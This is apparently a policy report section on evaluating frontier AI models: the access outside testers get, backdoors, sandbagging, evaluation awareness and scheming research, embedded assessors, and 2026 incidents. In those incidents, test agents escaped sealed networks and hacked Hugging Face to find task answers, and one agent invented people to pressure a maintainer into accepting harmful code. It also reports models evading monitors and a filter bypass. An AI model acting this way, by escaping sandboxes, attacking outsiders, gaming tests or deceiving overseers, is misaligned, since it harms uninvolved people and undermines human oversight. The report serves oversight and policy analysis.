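The 3/n formula limits what engineers can infer from tests without failures. In aviation, they get around this limit by analysing a design part by part, but a model's weights don't divide into parts with known functions and failure rates. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, are trying to identify such parts, but they can't yet produce anything like a fault tree for a frontier model.

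Without that analysis, testers can easily miss a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. An extreme case is a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has hidden in a model so that only a particular input triggers it. If the trigger is a sequence of six words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10^24 possibilities. Trying them all at a billion a second would take about 30 million years. A tester who could inspect the model's internals might find the backdoor sooner.

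### What each level of access shows

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviews what access outside testers get and what more they could learn if it were deeper. The table lists six kinds of access, roughly from the most common to the rarest.

| Access | What testers can do | What they can conclude | What stays uncertain |
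|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Ask questions and read the answers | How the product responds to the questions they tried | Whether a refusal hides an ability |
| Safeguards removed | Question a version that rarely refuses, with its filters off | More about what the model is able to do | What ordinary users could get from the released version |
| Visible reasoning | Read the working that the model writes before it answers | Whether a failure looks like inability, refusal or deliberate poor effort | Whether the written reasoning is complete and honest |
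| Further training | Train the model on their own examples | A more reliable estimate of the most it can do | Whether better training would bring out more |
| Activations and weights | Inspect and alter the calculations inside the model | Whether it has weaknesses that questions alone miss | What most of the calculations mean |
| Training data and records | Check what the model learned from and what earned a reward | Whether it had seen the test, and whether training rewarded bad behaviour | What behaviour the training actually produced |

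Even a little access to a model's internals can greatly reduce the testing needed. A model generates each word according to probabilities it calculates, and some testers can see these. Suppose a model would give a dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asked 1,000 times would have about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer, but one who could see the probabilities might find it on the first attempt.

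The usual labels for these levels of access are ambiguous. Charnock and colleagues count access to a version without safeguards as "black-box", since testers still see only inputs and outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts it in a separate category with access to training data and source code. Readers told that testers had black-box access may therefore not know whether the safeguards were on.

Developers can always study their own models from the inside. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) gives an external regulator brought in after an incident as the standard example of an investigator who sees only inputs, outputs and other external behaviour, so the people most likely to write a rule may have the least access.

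### How much does deeper access help?

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure its value. They trained small neural networks to do an auditor's job, and varied how much of the target model each network could see, how many queries it got and how large it was. The networks had three tasks:

- To estimate how differently a simple classifier treats two groups of people, more queries and larger networks helped more than seeing inside the classifier.
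- To detect a developer that reported a model's response to a different input in place of the real one, seeing inside was decisive.
- To detect lies by four large language models, access to one internal layer was crucial, but access to further layers was not. When the lies were of a kind that the networks had not met in training, seeing more layers did not always help.

These were laboratory tasks in which the researchers already knew the right answers. The first two used small classifiers, which are far simpler than frontier models. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that an auditor who sees more will always judge better.

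Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors can sometimes make up for limited access with more data or computing power. Charnock and colleagues think that different kinds of access are not substitutes for one another. For example, a backdoor may be very hard to find from outside, even with all the training data. Both views seem right for the flaws each group considers. A law that gave every auditor the same access would therefore grant too much for some questions and too little for others. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but leaves the term open, and Charnock and colleagues try to define it.

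### Why failing to find an ability doesn't prove that it is absent

Testers use prompts, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do, a process called elicitation. One success proves the model has the ability, but a failure could mean that it lacks the ability or that the testers used poor tools, gave up too soon or received a refusal. The model might also have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. After testing OpenAI's o3 in 2025, METR warned that a model might hide abilities in early tests and behave differently later, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI model to date*.

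When testers don't find a dangerous ability in a model, how much that should reassure officials depends on how good the testers are at finding it. Suppose officials think the model is equally likely to have or lack the ability. If the testers would find it 80% of the time when it exists, not finding it lowers the probability that the model has it from 50% to about 17%. If they would find it only 30% of the time, the probability falls only to about 41%.

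Researchers can estimate that success rate by hiding a trait in a model and asking testers to find it. Goyal and colleagues cite one such exercise, in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective and a team that could only query the model did not. The teams may also have differed in skill, so this is weak evidence about the value of access. But the method is promising, and a regulator could require testers to find planted faults before it relies on their failure to find real ones.

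How much testers can learn also depends on how long they have. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or repeat tests that went wrong. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, which is close to the 30-day maximum under the American executive order. AISI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

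### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes it harder to learn how the model will behave outside tests. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes joint research with Apollo on scheming, in which a model pretends to follow its developer's intentions while secretly pursuing something else. In one experimental training run, the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

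The researchers also trained two models not to take covert actions, such as lying or withholding information. The rate of such actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*. But the training also made the models mention more often that they might be in a test. A model took more covert actions when the researchers removed such remarks from its reasoning, and fewer when they added them. Awareness of being tested therefore explained at least part of the good behaviour, though this doesn't show how much.

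A test could understate how often a model breaks the rules if the model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 10% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. Testers will measure a rate of 9.8% if it suspects a test in 2% of tasks, 7.9% if it does so in 20.6%, and 1% if it does so in 90%, even though the model would be equally dangerous outside the test in all three cases.

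Apollo Research warned that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception might have reflected awareness of the tests. In July 2026 it found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models, according to its *Scheming research*. That is somewhat reassuring, but if Sol recognised tests more often than those models did, the comparison would make it look safer than it is.

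Testers often detect a model's awareness of being tested by reading its written reasoning, which developers don't always let them see. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI company. AISI could read the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models, but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5.

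Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful. OpenAI said in September 2026 that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, and GPT-6.2 was more aware of being tested and, in some tests, better at evading monitors. If a later model mentions tests less often, it may have stopped recognising them or just stopped writing about them.

If a model might have recognised a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere, and its failure to complete a dangerous task is weaker evidence that it can't do so. Evaluation awareness weakens evidence that a model can do something much less. Astra broke into the Zero Energy network, whether or not it knew that the network was a simulation.

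### OpenAI's four outside assessors

Tests on a finished model leave many questions unanswered, so some researchers want outsiders to work inside AI companies and study models during training. In September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent assessors "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

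| Assessor | What it will examine | What it gets | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect this | Selected models, training data and records, for six people over four months | OpenAI agrees the questions and chooses which staff may talk to Apollo |
| METR | Behaviour that departs from OpenAI's intentions in its largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Versions saved during training, records of what the model did, and monitoring data | One training run only |
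| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests of behaviour are good enough | Selected models, tests and results, for about six weeks | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Access to the models' internals | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some |

Apollo first asks whether training rewarded models for undermining their developer's control. Evaluators could not answer this directly by testing a finished model, so access to the training records is an advance.

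It is also a great improvement on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, had to keep to seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved. That is 18 working days in total, compared with about 500 for Apollo's team. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

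Even so, the assessors will see much less than an employee does. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, as the AI safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Employees can point out problems that an outsider would not think to ask about, but only if the employees can talk freely. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

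Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the company was retreating from Altman's promise. They have a dispute with OpenAI, but they worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation, and the published terms support them. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

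### Who chooses the assessors, and what can they publish?

OpenAI chose all four organisations, and in many cases it can also approve the individual researchers, according to Mother Jones. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Listed companies also choose their financial auditors, but the law specifies what those auditors must check, and regulators in many countries inspect their work. AI assessors have no comparable protection against a client that prefers a more lenient assessor.

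Assessors can face pressure to be lenient even when developers don't pay them. METR accepts no money for its assessments, but its *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access to their models and free use of them. METR may resist this pressure better than most assessors, since it publishes criticism of developers, but rules shouldn't depend on the character of a few assessors.

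As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were also seeking strict editorial control over embedded evaluators' reports, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information.

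Apollo's terms are better than the ones the companies reportedly wanted. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

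Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan evadir controles* (2026) notes that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo itself, for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. This may matter more than the redactions, because Apollo can warn readers about redacted evidence but can't judge the importance of evidence it has never seen.

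An earlier exercise came closer to producing evidence that could support a rule. In February and March 2026, METR examined the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using inside their own companies. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A fault that appeared at all four developers would be much better evidence for a general requirement than a fault that Apollo finds at OpenAI.

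### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which made outside assessment a political commitment. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees the rest.

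On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. The Accord is voluntary, so missing either date would not break the law.

The deadline does little to ensure that the audits are good. The Accord neither provides for a government-chosen auditor nor sets a common method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. One company could hire a team to study its training records for months, another could pay for a short review of its written procedures, and both could say they had an external auditor. OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The signatories did agree to meet regularly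 to develop standards, and the Accord allows that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

Auditors under the Accord report to the company's board committee, not to a government agency. The board can order repairs, but it can't write rules for the company's competitors. The known terms of OpenAI's agreements also don't appear to give any government a right to the unredacted evidence. Officials could read the published reports, and a company might show them more. If it did so in confidence, an American agency that wanted to base a rule on that evidence would face the *Portland Cement* problem.

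The European Commission is in a stronger position, since its power to demand documents from a developer might extend to an assessor's confidential report on a model sold in the EU. In the United States, Congress could require auditors to send CAISI the same core findings about every developer, along with a list of what each company had withheld. That would reduce the secrecy, but officials still would not know what a model will do in a situation that neither the developer nor the auditor thought to test.

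## What changes when a model has no fixed use and can act outside the test?

The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, and the FAA certifies an airliner within stated limits, such as a maximum speed and altitude. Testers can therefore try the product in roughly the conditions it will meet. But developers release frontier models for almost any task, and customers connect them to tools the testers never saw. During a test, a model may also take actions that affect people who aren't involved in the test.

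### The same model in a different job

Suppose a hospital tests a model that drafts letters to patients. Doctors read 1,000 drafts, find a wrong dose in five and correct the errors before the letters go out. The hospital reasonably decides to keep using the model. An online pharmacy then connects the same model to its ordering system so that the model can send out medicines by itself.

The hospital's error rate is a poor guide to what will happen at the pharmacy. The hospital's model worked from doctors' notes, but the pharmacy's works from what customers type, and some will lie to get opioids. Even at the same error rate, the pharmacy would send five people in every 1,000 the wrong dose because nobody checks its orders, whereas the hospital only had five drafts to correct. To estimate the harm, testers would have to know the tools, the users and the defences as well as the model.

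OpenAI acknowledges in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that benchmark thresholds "cannot capture every way a model may be used". After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it built a test of how readily a model attacks surrounding computer systems while working on hard hacking tasks. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that this tendency can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. That is reassuring for ChatGPT users, but a company that builds its own product on the model supplies its own instructions and software, so the rate in its product may differ from both of those OpenAI measured.

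### Why limits on exposure fail

Financial regulators cap the number of customers in a test, drug companies start with a few dozen people, and the FAA chose the sites for its drone pilot. Such limits work well when the harm falls mostly on the participants. If a drug injures one patient in ten, a trial of 50 people will injure about five. But one person with a model that is good at hacking could attack thousands of organisations that never agreed to take part. The Bank of England similarly recognised that limits on volume in its securities sandbox may not contain a cyber attack.

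A limit also needs someone to enforce it. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can count the users and cut them off. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards, and neither the developer nor a regulator can end the trial if something goes wrong.

Open models can also weaken the case for restricting closed ones. OpenAI limits its strongest hacking features to approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on one tier put them at a disadvantage, because attackers use open models with the safeguards removed. These researchers want more access for themselves, but their argument is plausible, and it gets stronger as the gap between open and closed models narrows.

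### The Hugging Face breach

Limits can also fail during testing, before release. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with reduced safeguards, on computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got online and broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to look for answers to their tasks. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests four days later.

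The test itself encouraged cheating. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have had no solution. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

OpenAI had also missed a warning. One of its teams noticed an agent using the internet without permission in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related failure in early July did not realise how serious the problem was. OpenAI already had software that checks a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not used it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

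Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to examine the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the missed warning in May, which would matter to anyone writing a rule on when developers must report or stop a test.

### AISI's 122 runs

Later that month AISI had its own incident, during a hacking exercise it ran 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

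In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of harm. Its staff stopped all the runs within an hour of an alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

AISI had given these agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to find out the most that the models could do, so the agents did not break out of anything. It had judged the risk of this setup acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

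The runs were not independent, so they don't establish that Mythos 5 misbehaves in about a fifth of such runs. Most of the actions belonged to one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, but in others it misbehaved although it had everything it needed. AISI can't yet tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. The runs do show that such behaviour is possible, and that a small number of runs doesn't guarantee a small effect on outsiders.

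Anthropic reported on 30 July that its models had got into real computer systems in three incidents because an outside testing company had left internet access open by mistake. The next week, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system after a mistake by an outside testing company, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

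Anthropic then paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models. It has since resumed them, but during the pause outside testers could not collect evidence on how well those models could hack. Regulators who depend on such evidence therefore have a practical interest in making the tests safe.

### What a test site would need

A financial regulator can supervise a test largely by approving a plan, limiting the number of customers and reading reports. If a payment goes missing, the firm can refund a customer whose name it knows. None of this would have stopped the incidents of July. A test site for frontier models would need more, and the changes that AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic have made since then suggest what:

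- **A sealed network.** Before it resumed external tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains, the company asked testers to block internet access by default and check the configuration before each evaluation. They should first let the model try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment.
- **Tasks that the model can complete.** Agents with an impossible task are more likely to look for a way around the rules. An ordinary sandbox firm that can't complete its test usually just stops.
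- **Clear instructions.** Testers should tell a model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that it has no access. Anthropic's models had been told the latter when it was false, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they found were real.
- **Monitoring that can stop a run.** Anthropic's new monitor blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. A weekly report would be far too slow.
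- **A plan for outsiders.** AISI had to notify GitHub, the website that its agents had used, and other people they had affected. A test site would also need rules on who compensates people who never agreed to take part.

The last point may be the hardest for a government. If its own institute runs the test on a company's model, the institute and the company could each reasonably blame the other for the damage.

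A site can have good staff and a large budget and still lack these protections. AISI has both, but it detected the problem through its general security monitoring rather than through anything designed for the exercise.

### Safer tests and realistic tests

AISI had a good reason to allow internet access, because a human attacker would have it. In a sealed test, a model can't download a tool it needs or look up a recently discovered flaw. Testers can supply some tools in advance, but they have to guess which ones the model would use. A sealed test may therefore underestimate what a model can do.

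Testing before release may also miss misconduct. After the July incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of such severe misalignment (behaviour contrary to the developer's intentions). It has since added a test that gives the model a faulty hacking task with no permitted solution. The incidents improved Anthropic's tests, but they also exposed outsiders to some of the risk.

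Testers can avoid some of this risk by simulating the outside world. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment, where no real company was in danger, and planted tempting targets around them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra may have behaved better because OpenAI had trained it to respect limits, or because it recognised the simulation.

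Models can also mistake a real system for a simulation. Anthropic's preliminary investigation suggests that its models may have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, because their instructions described a simulation. If so, they might have been more careful had they known the system was real.

A sensible compromise is to start with a sealed test and then open access to a few chosen websites, with live monitoring. AISI is building controls that would allow this. But officials would still have to decide how much risk to outsiders they will accept for a more realistic result. Unlike the people who bear most of the risk in a drug trial, these outsiders can't refuse to take part.

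### Testing one use at a time

One reply is that regulators could test the important uses separately, as most AI sandboxes already do, so no single test has to cover every use. This works well for the hospital letters, because the hospital knows which tools, users and checks are involved. A few such trials in different hospitals could support a rule on AI-drafted letters.

Testing works less well for the model as a whole. Twenty tasks, ten tools and five kinds of user make 1,000 combinations, and an attacker can choose one that nobody has tested.

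The reply is stronger if the developer can restrict the model to certain uses. In June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that blocked most hacking work, including many harmless requests, to leave a margin for error. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners. A regulator could test whether the forbidden uses of a model restricted in this way stay blocked, which is much less work than testing every permitted use.

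The filters then have to withstand attempts to bypass them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon bypassed them and had Fable 5 identify several software flaws. Their report led to the export controls of 12 June. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, so this bypass probably gave attackers little extra help. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also interferes with ordinary programming more often.

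Such filters would not help with the pharmacy. Sending out medicines is a legitimate use, and a model could do it badly without breaking any of the developer's rules.

### Is staged release a supervised trial?

Developers could also treat the early stages of a release as the trial. They already give some models to a small group first, and Executive Order 14409 provides for early access by trusted partners. A staged release resembles the phases of a drug trial, except that a drug company decides in advance what to measure, and the FDA sees the results and can stop the next phase.

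Anthropic's Project Glasswing produced the most data. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security companies, had checked 1,752 of them and found 91% were real and 62% were serious. But the maintainers had repaired only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. This backlog is useful evidence for policy because any model that finds flaws this quickly will probably create a similar one.

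Software makers received the details of flaws in their products, and partners had agreed to share findings, but the public received only totals and a few examples. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. Anthropic had withheld details because attackers could use unrepaired flaws, but that is no reason to keep the full data from a regulator.

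The first stage was also a poor test of the next. Mythos Preview's users were vetted defenders, so their experience could not show how often criminals would misuse a public version. The public version also depended on filters that the partners' version largely lacked, whereas drug companies give patients in later phases the same drug they tested in earlier ones.

On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that, as far as the company knew, no developer had yet built the safeguards a general release would need. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. It had evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were strong, because the American government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat them without finding a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. But neither Glasswing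 announcement specified what test result would be good enough, so outsiders could not check whether Fable 5 had met a standard or Anthropic had just decided it was ready.

The government had no agreed standard either. Its order of 12 June gave no specific details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily attackers can use it and how easily they can find it. These scores could be the basis for a stopping rule, but the proposal calls for quick repairs of the jailbreaks with the worst scores and sets no score at which a release must stop.

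OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol was in one respect a better trial, because it was partly meant to test whether the safeguards let legitimate users do their normal work. *The Federal Gate* (Park, 2026) reports that about 20 organisations took part. The general release followed 13 days after the preview began. A trial of that size and length can show that a filter often blocks ordinary programming, but it is too small and short to detect rare misuse.

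A test result did lead OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release. Its safety framework requires stronger safeguards for a model that reaches the "critical" level, and OpenAI built them during the delay, then judged for itself that they were sufficient. It gave the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers first, with approved defenders to follow, but did not name in its announcement any result that would keep those features from the defenders. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to widen access, because it regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue (Fortune, 2026).

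GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI released to a small group of customers on 5 November, is a clearer example. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI said the same day that it would extend access to all approved customers of that Daybreak tier over the following weeks. OpenAI could still change its plan if something went wrong, but it announced the wider release before the limited one could produce any results.

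Public bodies have begun to collect some data of their own. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and its computer emergency team, CERT-EU, used several companies' models to review 27 software projects. Maintainers had assessed 88 of the possible flaws found and confirmed 95% of them, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. The agencies published a report, so legislators don't have to rely on a developer's summary. But these figures, like Anthropic's, measure how useful the models are to defenders, not how dangerous they would be if attackers used them.

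A government and a developer could agree on conditions before the first stage begins, such as requiring that hired attackers fail to defeat the filters within a set number of hours and that maintainers repair half of the serious flaws reported to them. The second condition would have delayed Glasswing's expansion if the repair rate had stayed near the 14% of late May, although Anthropic thought it was undercounting repairs and expected many more soon. The delay would have given maintainers time to catch up, but it would also have kept the model from new partners that run power, water and health systems, when Anthropic expected many rivals to have similar models within six to twelve months.
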